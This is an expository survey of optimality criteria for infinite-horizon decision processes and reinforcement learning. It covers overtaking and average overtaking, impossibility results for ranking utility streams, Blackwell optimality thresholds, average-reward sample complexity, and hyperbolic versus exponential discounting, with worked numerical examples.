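Economists faced the problem of infinite sums before computer scientists did. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount the enjoyment of later generations, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible". To get a finite sum, he assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called bliss, and minimized the total shortfall from it. The bias in average-reward problems likewise sums differences from a reference level, the gain. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1965) and David Gale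 (1967) compared the running totals of two economic growth programmes directly, which requires no reference level.

In 1966, Arthur Veinott brought comparisons of this kind to Markov decision processes, but he compared averages of the running totals. His reason for averaging is clear from an example that Jonsson adapts from Denardo and Miller's *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (1968).

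A process alternates between an "on" state, which pays 2, and an "off" state, which pays 0. At the start the agent makes its only choice. It can take 2 and enter the off state, or take a reward c and enter the on state. The resulting streams are (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (c, 2, 0, 2, …). Both have a gain of 1, whatever c is, so by the average-reward criterion the agent may take the 2 even if c is a million. For c = 0.5 the totals are:

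| Steps | Total after taking 2 | Total after taking 0.5 | Lead of the first | Average lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two streams alternate in having the higher total reward at each step, and the lead never shrinks. Neither stream is at least as good as the other under overtaking or catching-up, so neither criterion has an optimal policy here. More generally, the lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so no policy is optimal for any c strictly between 0 and 2.

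The average-reward optimality equation explains the oscillation. A policy that is greedy for a solution h collects an expected total of Ng + h(start) − E[h(s_N)] in N steps, so the totals of two such policies from the same start differ only by the difference in the expected bias h of their states at step N. With c = 1, both choices are greedy. The agent that took 2 is always in the opposite state from the other agent, one on and one off, and both switch at every step. The biases of the two states differ by 1, so the lead alternates between 1 and −1. *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* also uses a solution of the optimality equation to characterize overtaking-optimal strategies, and gives sufficient and necessary conditions for finite state spaces. If every stationary policy is aperiodic, the distribution of s_N converges, and so does the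 lead between any two of these policies with equal gains, so catching-up can rank them.

One fix is to weaken the definition of "optimal" so that a policy qualifies if no other policy is strictly better from every state. Jonsson notes that studies of economic growth have often used this version. The example then has an optimal policy, but the definition doesn't help choose between the two choices, because both qualify for every c between 0 and 2.

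### Averaging the running totals

Veinott's criterion, now usually called average overtaking, replaces the lead by its average so far. Stream u is at least as good as v if

lim inf (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N)/N ≥ 0.

In the example, the average lead tends to 1 − c, so the agent should take the 2 if c is below 1 and the reward c if c is above 1. The choices tie at c = 1. Denardo and Miller proved Veinott's conjecture that every finite process has a policy that follows one fixed rule and is optimal in this sense.

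For policies with equal gains, the average lead tends to the difference between their biases. Average overtaking therefore selects a policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. The lazy transformation that made value iteration converge, in which the process stays in its current state with probability one half, would also end the oscillation. The lead would then settle at 2(1 − c), which has the same sign as the average lead.

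Averaging loses some distinctions between streams. Suppose the running total of u is 1 ahead of that of v at dates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and level with it at all other dates. Then u is strictly better under overtaking and catching-up, but its average lead goes to zero, so average overtaking treats the streams as equally good. Delay also makes no difference under average overtaking. An agent that can leave for a reward of 1 does equally well whether it leaves now or in a million steps, but worse if it never leaves.

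In finite processes, the same policies are optimal under average overtaking and under one of Blackwell's criteria, in which the discount factor approaches one. Flynn's *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* shows that the optimal policies can differ when the number of states is infinite.

### Streams that averaging cannot rank

Averaging works on regular oscillations, but it can fail when the oscillations get slower and slower. Let u give a reward of 1 at date 1 and 2 at dates 4, 16, 64 and so on, and let v give a reward of 2 at dates 2, 8, 32 and so on. In total reward, u leads by 1 for one step, then v leads by 1 for two steps, u for four, v for eight, and so on. The average lead keeps swinging between about 1/3 and −1/3, so average overtaking does not rank the pair. Averaging a second time makes the swings smaller but does not end them.

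We could look for another ranking that compares every pair of reward streams. Suppose it is consistent, meaning that if u is at least as good as v and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. Suppose it also meets two modest requirements. First, raising the reward at one date and lowering none must make a stream better, which economists call the Pareto principle. Second, the ranking must treat all dates alike, so swapping the rewards at two dates must leave a stream equally good. Discounting violates the second requirement.

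Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of this kind is continuous in the sup norm, so for some streams, arbitrarily small changes to the entries reverse a strict preference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no such ranking can be represented by a numerical score, continuous or not. A short proof uses streams of zeros and ones. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has reward 1 at every date n with qₙ < r and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. Any score representing the ranking would therefore be higher for y(r) than for x(r).

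For any number s larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has reward 1 at infinitely many dates where x(r) has reward 0. Moving the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those dates leaves its score unchanged. The resulting stream is never above x(s) and is below it at infinitely many dates, so y(r) scores less than x(s). The intervals from the score of x(r) to the score of y(r) therefore never overlap for different r, and each contains a fraction. That would give a different fraction for every real number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

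Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without a score exists. His proof uses the axiom of choice, the assumption that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of nonempty sets, even without a rule for picking. Zame proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. He supposes that the ranking is measurable, so that when two streams are drawn at random, with every entry uniform between 0 and 1, there is a definite probability that the first is better. Reordering finitely many entries does not affect the ranking, so by the Hewitt–Savage law of probability theory this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry the second stream is better with the same probability. Both probabilities cannot be 1, so both are 0, and almost all pairs of streams tie.

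Zame then fixes a stream x that ties with almost all others. He considers the streams whose nth entry is at most bₙ, a number just below 1, and chooses these caps so that more than half of all streams satisfy them. Raising the nth entry of each such stream by (1 − bₙ)/2 keeps it within range and gives a set of streams that is just as large. By the Pareto principle, the raised streams are better than the originals, almost all of which tie with x. More than half of all streams are therefore better than x, which contradicts the fact that x ties with almost all of them.

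No measurable ranking exists, then. Zame deduces that the usual axioms of set theory, plus the weak form of choice that suffices for most of economics and classical analysis, are not enough to prove that any such ranking exists, measurable or not, and nobody can write one down explicitly. His paper also claimed that even a non-measurable ranking leaves almost all pairs unranked or tied. Greinecker and Nielsen refute that claim in a correction under the same title by constructing a ranking that strictly orders almost every pair. They confirm the other theorems.

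*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion for streams that contain only zeros and ones. For any infinite set of dates S = {n₁, n₂, n₃, …}, Lauwers builds two streams. The first is 1 from n₁ until just before n₂, from n₃ until just before n₄, and so on, and the second is 1 in the gaps, from n₂ until just before n₃, from n₄ until just before n₅, and so on. If the second stream is better, dropping n₁ from S reverses the ranking, because the streams exchange roles and the one that was already worse loses its first run of ones. If the second stream is not better, dropping other dates makes it better. Every infinite set of dates therefore has an infinite subset that gives the opposite result, and a ranking with this property would yield what mathematicians call a non-Ramsey set, after a second paper that Ramsey published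 in 1928. Lauwers explains that proving such a set exists also takes more than the weak form of choice.

### Streams from a finite decision process

These impossibility results concern all bounded streams, but a decision process generates far fewer. In a finite process, a policy that always uses the same rule produces expected rewards that consist of a repeating pattern plus a remainder that decays geometrically. If two such policies have equal gains, the average lead of one over the other always converges, so average overtaking ranks every pair of them. The slowly oscillating streams above arise only from policies that change their rule over time. The optimal policy that Denardo and Miller proved to exist is at least as good as any of these policies, so they don't prevent us from finding the best one.

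Jonsson asks whether another criterion could do as well as average overtaking, and lists five conditions for a ranking of reward streams. The first two are the Pareto principle and indifference to swapping the rewards at two dates. The third concerns streams cut off at some date, with all later rewards set to zero. If one stream beats another at every cutoff from some date on, it must be at least as good as the other. The last two require that the ranking stay the same when the same first reward is put in front of both streams, or when the same stream is added to both. Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies all five conditions, any policy it ranks as optimal among policies that keep to one rule is also optimal under average overtaking. The theorem does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists, since the overtaking and catching-up criteria satisfy the conditions and sometimes have none.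 If the ranking can also compare all streams from such policies and satisfies a continuity condition, it agrees with average overtaking on all of them.

A second characterization needs only the Pareto principle, invariance to adding the same stream to both streams being compared, and a compensation principle that Jonsson takes from his work with Mark Voorneveld. Under the compensation principle, delaying a stream by one step and filling the gap with the stream's average leaves it equally good. In the on-off example, taking c first delays the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) by one step. Its average is 1, so the two choices are equally good exactly when c = 1.

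For two streams u and v with equal gains, the proof applies the compensation principle to the stream of leads, D = (D₁, D₂, …). Each reward difference is the change in the lead, so u − v equals D minus the delayed stream (0, D₁, D₂, …). Adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking, so u is at least as good as v exactly when D is at least as good as (0, D₁, D₂, …). By the compensation principle, that holds exactly when the average of D is at least 0, which is average overtaking. The result depends mainly on this principle, which specifies exactly how much reward compensates for a one-step delay. Someone who thinks the right amount is more or less than the stream's average has no reason to accept the conclusion.

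## Letting the discount factor approach one

When γ is close enough to one, discounting ranks policies first by gain and then by bias, as average overtaking does. It also breaks ties that average overtaking leaves. The proof compares a policy's discounted value with its gain and bias.

### The discounted value near one

Take a policy that follows one fixed rule, with gain g and bias h. A natural guess for its discounted value is U(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s), since a steady reward of g is worth g/(1 − γ). Substituting U into the discounted Bellman equation and using the two equations for g and h from policy evaluation leaves a gap between the two sides of

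(1 − γ) × (expected bias of the next state).

The same gap recurs at every later step, discounted, so the true value is

V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) − (1 − γ) E[h(s₁) + γh(s₂) + γ²h(s₃) + …],

where s₁, s₂, … are the states that follow s. The last term is a weighted average of future biases, with weights that add up to one. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over a longer and longer stretch of time, so the term approaches the long-run average of the bias, which is zero.

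For an owner who repairs the machine only when it is worn, the average reward g is 5/6, and the bias is 0.139 for a good machine and −0.694 for a worn one. With γ = 0.9, g/(1 − γ) plus the bias gives 8.472 for a good machine and 7.639 for a worn one, against true discounted values of 8.475 and 7.627. With γ = 0.99, the errors are about a tenth as large.

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell (1962) and its continuation to Veinott (1969). Veinott's series uses the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to one:

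γV = g/ρ + h + ρh₁ + ρ²h₂ + …

Each new coefficient is minus the bias that the same policy would have if every state paid the previous coefficient as its reward.

When γ is close to one, most of each value is the constant g/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, both of the machine's values are above 832, but they differ by only 0.83. The constant can slow down an algorithm that fits a formula to the values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied a method that estimates a policy's values from observed transitions. As γ approaches one, the discounted version of the method finds the same relative values as the average-reward version, and learns in a similar way if the programmer scales the constant part of the formula appropriately. They suggest that poor scaling may explain the computational advantages that earlier experiments found for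 the average-reward version.

### Gain first, then bias, then finer terms

If two policies have gains g and g′ and biases h and h′, their values differ by (g − g′)/(1 − γ) + (h − h′), plus a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches one. If the gains differ, the first term eventually outweighs the others. At the fork, the road to the better state has gain 1 and bias −1, while the road that gives a reward of 5 on the way has gain 0 and bias 5. Their values are equal when 1/(1 − γ) = 6, so a discounted agent takes the road with the reward of 5 whenever γ is below 5/6.

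Veinott turned this order into a family of criteria. A policy π is d-sensitive optimal, for d = −1, 0, 1, and so on, if for every other policy π′ and every state s

lim inf (1 − γ)^(−d) [V^π(s) − V^π′(s)] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

For d = −1, the difference is multiplied by 1 − γ, so only the gains matter. For d = 0, policies with equal gains are ranked by their biases, as under average overtaking. Each further increase of d by one adds the next coefficient of the series as a tie-breaker.

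Some ties can be broken only with these finer terms. Average overtaking ignores delay, so it ranks a reward of 1 now equal to a reward of 1 in the next step. Their discounted values are 1 and γ, so the criterion with d = 1 ranks the earlier reward higher. The streams (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0) tie even at d = 1, because their totals and average delays are equal. Their discounted values, 1 + γ² and 2γ, differ by (1 − γ)², so the first stream ranks higher at d = 2.

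Only finitely many tie-breakers matter, because in a process with n states, a policy that is optimal for d = n − 2 is optimal for every larger d. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) credit this result to Veinott in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*. They prove that in deterministic problems with whole-number rewards of size at most W, a d of order √(n log W) is enough.

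### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below one. These are exactly the policies that are d-sensitive optimal for every d.

Every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to one. For a fixed policy, the discounted Bellman equation is a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ, so the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a threshold below one above which the ranking of these policies in each state doesn't change. A policy that is optimal at one γ between that threshold and one is therefore optimal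 at all of them.

With infinitely many choices, the values of γ at which one choice overtakes another can get arbitrarily close to one. Suppose the agent picks a whole number N and receives 2 − 1/N after N steps. For each N, waiting N + 1 steps is better than waiting N once γ is close enough to one, so no choice is Blackwell optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that two thresholds are easy to confuse: the discount factor above which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal, and the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The third gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. The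 first action is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, so the first threshold is 1/2. At γ = 3/4, however, the third action is also worth 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem there may return it. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

The example also shows that a policy can be optimal, stop being optimal and become optimal again as γ increases. The first action is best for γ below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct processes in which the optimal policy switches back and forth between two policies any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Finding that the same policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore does not prove that it is Blackwell optimal.

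### A small reward now or a larger one later

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the threshold with a process that has one decision. In state 0 the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 "after five time steps". Suppose that each choice leads back to state 0 in five steps and that the reward of 2 comes on the fifth step, so it is discounted by γ⁴. Going left is then worth 1/(1 − γ⁵) and going right is worth 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵), so the agent goes right when 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ > 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.841. (If the reward of 2 came a full five steps after the immediate one, the switch would be at 0.871.) An agent with γ = 0.8 always goes left and averages a reward of 0.2 per step instead of 0.4.

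A longer delay moves the threshold towards one:

| Steps of discounting on the reward of 2 | Threshold γ | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.841 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,443 |

For long delays, the effective horizon has to be about 1.44 times the delay. A smaller late reward also raises the threshold for γ. If the late reward is 1.01 instead of 2, a delay of four steps requires γ above 0.9975.

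No fixed γ below one therefore works for every problem. For a finite collection of finite problems, any γ below one but above the largest of their thresholds works for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact for collections of reasoning tasks that always end. This fact does not help a programmer who does not know the thresholds. Naik and colleagues note that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which is not known beforehand, and that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches one.

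### How close to one is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor that assumes nothing about how the states are connected. They require only that the rewards and probabilities be fractions with a known common denominator. The last discount factor below 1 at which two policies' values cross is then a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and so is 1. By a theorem in number theory, different roots of such a polynomial are separated by a minimum distance that depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. Subtracting this distance from 1 gives the bound.

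The bound is valid but very loose. For the machine, it guarantees a Blackwell optimal policy only at effective horizons above about 5 × 10¹⁶, but the optimal policy stops changing once γ passes 5/9, an effective horizon of 2.25.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which gives much smaller polynomials. If there are n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W, and probabilities with common denominator M, the effective horizon at the threshold is at most

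1 + 4WM^(n−1) × C,

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. With the machine's rewards doubled to make them whole numbers, this is 121.

The factor M^(n−1) is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a process equivalent to a gamble in which each attempt gives a reward of −1 and succeeds only if nine events, each with probability 1/10, happen in a row. Any failure sends the agent back to the start, and after a success the agent earns 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds, so trying has the higher gain, but success takes about a billion attempts on average. A discounted agent therefore tries only if its effective horizon is at least about a billion steps, even though the process has only ten states.

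Value iteration is impractical at such a γ because the number of sweeps grows with the effective horizon. The running time of linear programming depends instead on the number of digits in γ, and Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to find a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time. This approach is not known to work for two-player games, and Gaubert and colleagues say their bounds do not give a fast algorithm there.

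Much smaller horizons are enough in easier cases. Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ suffices when all transitions are deterministic and only the gain matters, even with two players.

### Solving average-reward problems with a discount

An agent that accepts a gain within ε of the best does not need the Blackwell discount factor. Let the process be weakly communicating, so the best gain g is the same from every state, and let H be the span of the optimal bias h, which is the bias of a Blackwell optimal policy.

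In the table g/(1 − γ) + h(s) − min h, the part h(s) − min h is never negative, so multiplying it by γ cannot raise it. By the optimality equation, applying the discounted Bellman operator to the table therefore raises no entry. Since the operator is monotone, the optimal discounted values V* are nowhere above the table, so they are at most g/(1 − γ) + H. The same argument with max h in place of min h shows that they are at least g/(1 − γ) − H.

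The values of a policy also give a lower bound on its gain. In the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, average both sides over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The average value equals the gain plus γ times the average value, so it is the gain divided by 1 − γ. The gain is therefore at least 1 − γ times the smallest value in the table. If the policy's discounted values are within e of the optimal ones, then

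loss of gain ≤ (1 − γ)(H + e).

With an exact solution, setting γ = 1 − ε/H keeps the loss to at most ε. In the two-choice example, H is 3.2 and the worse policy loses 0.2, so this bound guarantees the right choice for any γ above 0.9375, although the switch to the better policy actually happens at 0.841.

An approximate solution with e = H only doubles the loss. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) uses this fact when the transition probabilities are unknown but a simulator can produce a next state for any state and action. The method draws the same number of samples for each of the SA state-action pairs, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. It estimates the probabilities from these samples, adds a tiny random amount to each reward, and solves the estimated process with γ = 1 − ε/(12H).

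The standard bound for an error of e in a discounted problem is of order SA/((1 − γ)³e²) samples. With e = H and 1 − γ proportional to ε/H, this is SAH/ε³. Zurek and Chen reduce it to

SAH/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower bound. The improvement comes from the variance of the discounted return. In general this variance can be of order 1/(1 − γ)², because returns range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). But the values of different states differ only by an amount of order H, since the large constant g/(1 − γ) is the same for all of them. A block of H steps therefore contributes a variance of order H², and there are about 1/((1 − γ)H) blocks in an effective horizon, so the total is of order H/(1 − γ).

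The method fails if the best gain depends on the starting state. In an example from Zurek and Chen, one action gives a reward of 1 per step for T steps on average, then 0 forever. The other gives 0.5 per step forever. The second action has the higher gain, but a discounted agent prefers the first until its effective horizon exceeds T + 1. The span H is 0 in this process, so it does not show how long the horizon must be. Zurek and Chen therefore add a parameter B, the longest expected time that any policy spends in transient states. With γ = 1 − ε/(12(B + H)), order SA(B + H)/ε² samples suffice for any finite process, and no method can do better in general.

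### When the span is unknown

Choosing γ requires an upper bound on H. Zurek and Chen prove that no number of samples that depends on H alone is enough to find a useful one. For any number of samples, there are two four-state processes that cannot be reliably distinguished with that many samples, even though one has H = 1 and the other has H as large as one likes. One could instead use the diameter D, the longest expected time between two states by the quickest route. It can be estimated and is never smaller than H, but it may be far larger.

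*Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) gives a method that neither uses nor estimates H. With k samples for each state-action pair, the method solves the estimated process for several discount factors, with effective horizons that are powers of two between √k and k. For each discount factor, it computes a lower bound on the gain of the resulting policy. This bound is 1 − γ times the smallest estimated value, minus an allowance for sampling error that grows with the span of the estimated values. The method keeps the policy with the highest bound. That policy's loss is of order √(H/k), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same accuracy as before.

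The algorithm doubles the number of samples until a lower bound on the policy's gain and an upper bound on the best gain are within a chosen ε of each other. This again takes order SAH/ε² samples. It does not contradict the result about indistinguishable processes, because certifying one policy's gain does not require estimating H.

Another of their algorithms can need fewer samples if some nearly optimal policy has a much smaller span than H. Undiscounted methods have also dropped the requirement to know H. According to Kar and colleagues, one such method, by Lee and colleagues, combines anchored value iteration with sampling and needs order SAH²/ε² samples, H times as many as the discounted method.

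## Exponential and hyperbolic discounting: which plans an agent will keep

Discounting by γ gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, and economists call such weights exponential. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons instead choose as if the weight were 1/(1 + kt), for some positive k. These hyperbolic weights fall steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that. An agent that uses them can make a plan and then drop it when the time comes, even if it has learned nothing new.

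### How a plan reverses

Let k = 1 and let each step be a day. If the agent can have 10 now or 15 tomorrow, it values them at 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10. If the same choice is ten days away, the values are 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. As the date approaches, the values change as follows:

| Days until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15, one day later |
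|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

The agent is indifferent on the day before, and on the day itself it takes the 10.

With exponential weights, a reward of 10 after t days is worth 10γᵗ, and a reward of 15 a day later is worth 15γᵗ⁺¹. Both values contain the factor γᵗ, so whatever t is, the agent prefers the 15 if γ is above 2/3 and the 10 if γ is below 2/3. Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the weights of two dates depends only on the number of days between them. With hyperbolic weights, the ratio of a day's weight to the previous day's is (1 + t)/(2 + t), where t is the number of days until the earlier day. This ratio is 1/2 when the earlier day is today and 11/12 when it is ten days away, so a day's delay matters much less when both days are far off.

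### Weights that never reverse

An agent is time-consistent if the plan it judges best now still seems best to it when the later steps come due. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan at any time. He proved that if the weight of a future date depends on its distance from the present, the person keeps every plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate, which makes them exponential.

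Strotz distinguished weighting a pleasure by how far away it is from weighting it by its calendar date. Someone may give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. That weight stays the same as the day approaches, so it does not cause a preference reversal.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cover both cases by letting the weights change with the agent's age. Let dₙ(t) be the weight that an agent of age n gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age n, there is a constant αₙ such that

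dₙ(t) = αₙ d₁(t) for all dates t from n onwards.

If the condition holds, ageing multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same positive number, so the ranking of plans stays the same. For the converse, suppose two rewards at different dates are sized so that the agent values them equally at age 1. If the ratio of their weights were different at age n, the agent would prefer one of them at that age. Reducing that reward slightly would then make the agent prefer the other at age 1, while its preference at age n stayed the same.

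Strotz's result follows from this condition. If weights depend only on distance, then d₂(t + 1) = d₁(t). The condition gives d₂(t + 1) = α₂ d₁(t + 1), so each weight is 1/α₂ times the one before it, which makes the weights exponential.

An agent also keeps its plans if it uses any fixed list of weights for calendar dates. For example, it can give full weight to every reward up to a known final date and none afterwards. It can also use power discounting, which gives date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this as an effective choice because the agent's horizon grows with its age. For β = 2, an agent of age 1 prefers 10 now to 15 one step later, because the later reward counts for a quarter as much. At age 10 it prefers the 15, because the ratio is then (10/11)² = 0.83. At age 1 it already preferred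 15 at date 11 to 10 at date 10, because the weights of those dates are fixed, so it never changes a plan.

### When the agent knows it will change its mind

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At step n, the agent can stop and collect n/(n + 1), or go on. It gives full weight to rewards in the current and next steps, and none to later ones. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 in the next step, so it goes on, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, so it goes on again. It never stops, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 plans at the start to stop at step 3, and does so.

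Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee their own reversals. The first is precommitment, which removes the later choice. His examples were Christmas Clubs, savings plans that people join despite low returns, and his own choice to take his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. Ten days ahead, the agent with k = 1 would give up as much as 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 in immediate reward to guarantee getting the 15.

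The second strategy, consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the agent will carry out. Suppose that, ten days ahead, the agent can give up the choice between 10 and 15 for a certain 12 on day ten. Ten days ahead, the 12 is worth 12/11 = 1.09. An agent that trusts its plan to wait for the 15 declines the 12 and ends up with 10, while an agent that foresees taking the 10 accepts the 12.

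Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses the action for its own step and judges the outcome by its own weights. In a finite problem, working backwards from the last step finds a plan that no player wants to depart from. They prove that such a plan also exists in infinite problems if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and rewards in the far future contribute almost nothing.

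There may be several such plans. If the agent that only looks two steps ahead expects to stop at step 2, it is right to go on at step 1. If it expects to go on at step 2, it gains nothing it counts by waiting, so it should stop at step 1. Stopping at every even step and stopping at every odd step are therefore both stable, but the first plan yields 2/3 and the second 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent weights. They also prove that small departures from consistency do little harm, since the loss has a bound that shrinks with the differences between the weights at different ages. Rounding errors in exponential weights therefore cannot cause serious reversals.

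### Why one Bellman equation is not enough

An agent that discounts exponentially ranks later rewards the same way today and tomorrow. The Bellman equation therefore needs only one number from the next state, its value, which it multiplies by γ to discount it to the present.

With hyperbolic weights, no formula can compute today's value from tomorrow's alone. Suppose one state gives a reward of 10 on arrival, and another gives 20 a day after arrival. On arrival, both are worth 10. The day before, the first is worth 10/2 = 5 and the second 20/3 = 6.67, so two states with equal values tomorrow can have different values today.

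Weights that are time-consistent but not exponential still give a Bellman equation, but its factors depend on the date. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) divides the value at each date t by Γ_t, the total weight of all dates from t onwards. If γ_t is the weight of date t, today's reward is multiplied by γ_t/Γ_t and the next value by Γ_{t+1}/Γ_t. With exponential weights, these factors are 1 − γ and γ at every date. With power discounting they change with the date, so a table of values needs a separate entry for every state and date.

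### Hyperbolic values from many exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem with the identity

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t).

The average of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is the hyperbolic weight with k = 1. The hyperbolic value of a fixed policy is therefore the average of its exponential values, as long as these sums are finite. For example, a reward of 20 two days away is worth 20γ² under each γ, and these values average to 20/3, as before. A similar integral gives the hyperbolic weight for any k. Each exponential value has its own Bellman equation, so an agent can learn them all with ordinary Q-learning and then combine them.

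A steady reward of 1 has the hyperbolic value 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end. The identity also requires a single policy. If the agent learns the values for each γ under the best policy for that γ, the average mixes different policies and may not be the value of any of them.

In practice the agent learns a limited number of values and approximates the integral by a weighted sum. For Atari 2600 video games, Fedus and colleagues used ten discount factors and kept them at or below 0.99, because learning can become unstable when γ is closer to one. They built on Rainbow, an agent that learns Q-values with a neural network. The ten sets of Q-values shared the network, except that each had its own small final layer.

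The hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs per game. A second agent, built to find out why, learned the same sets of values but chose its actions with a single fixed discount factor. It performed nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, and the difference was not significant. "Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" therefore credits the gains to learning over several horizons at once, which gives the shared network additional prediction tasks to learn from. The paper describes this result as unsurprising, because Atari games contain little of the uncertain risk that would justify hyperbolic weights.

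Across the 60 games in their final table, the agent with a fixed discount factor for acting scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. With only three runs per game, the smaller differences mean little. In Seaquest, the agent scored about 65,000 and Rainbow about 11,800, while in Private Eye the agent scored about 900 and Rainbow about 21,600. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the research on learning over several horizons.

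### An unknown risk of termination

A constant, known chance of the process ending at each step has the same effect as exponential discounting. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) showed that an unknown chance can lead to hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose the process ends at a constant rate λ, so that it survives for t days with probability e^(−λt). The agent does not know λ. Its belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. The probability of surviving t days is then the average over all possible rates:

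∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

An agent that cares only about expected reward should weight each reward by this survival probability. The weights fall more slowly at long delays because a process that has lasted that long probably has a low hazard rate. For k = 1, the daily survival probability e^(−λ) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so averaging over hazard rates gives the same result as the earlier average over discount factors.

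Fedus and colleagues tested this link in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i has length i² and gives a reward of i. The episode may end before the agent gets there, because of a hidden risk that is redrawn for each episode with k = 0.05. The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.975 still chooses a best path, but it values path 10 at 0.80 instead of 1.67. The hyperbolic agent's mean squared error over all paths was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single γ they tried.

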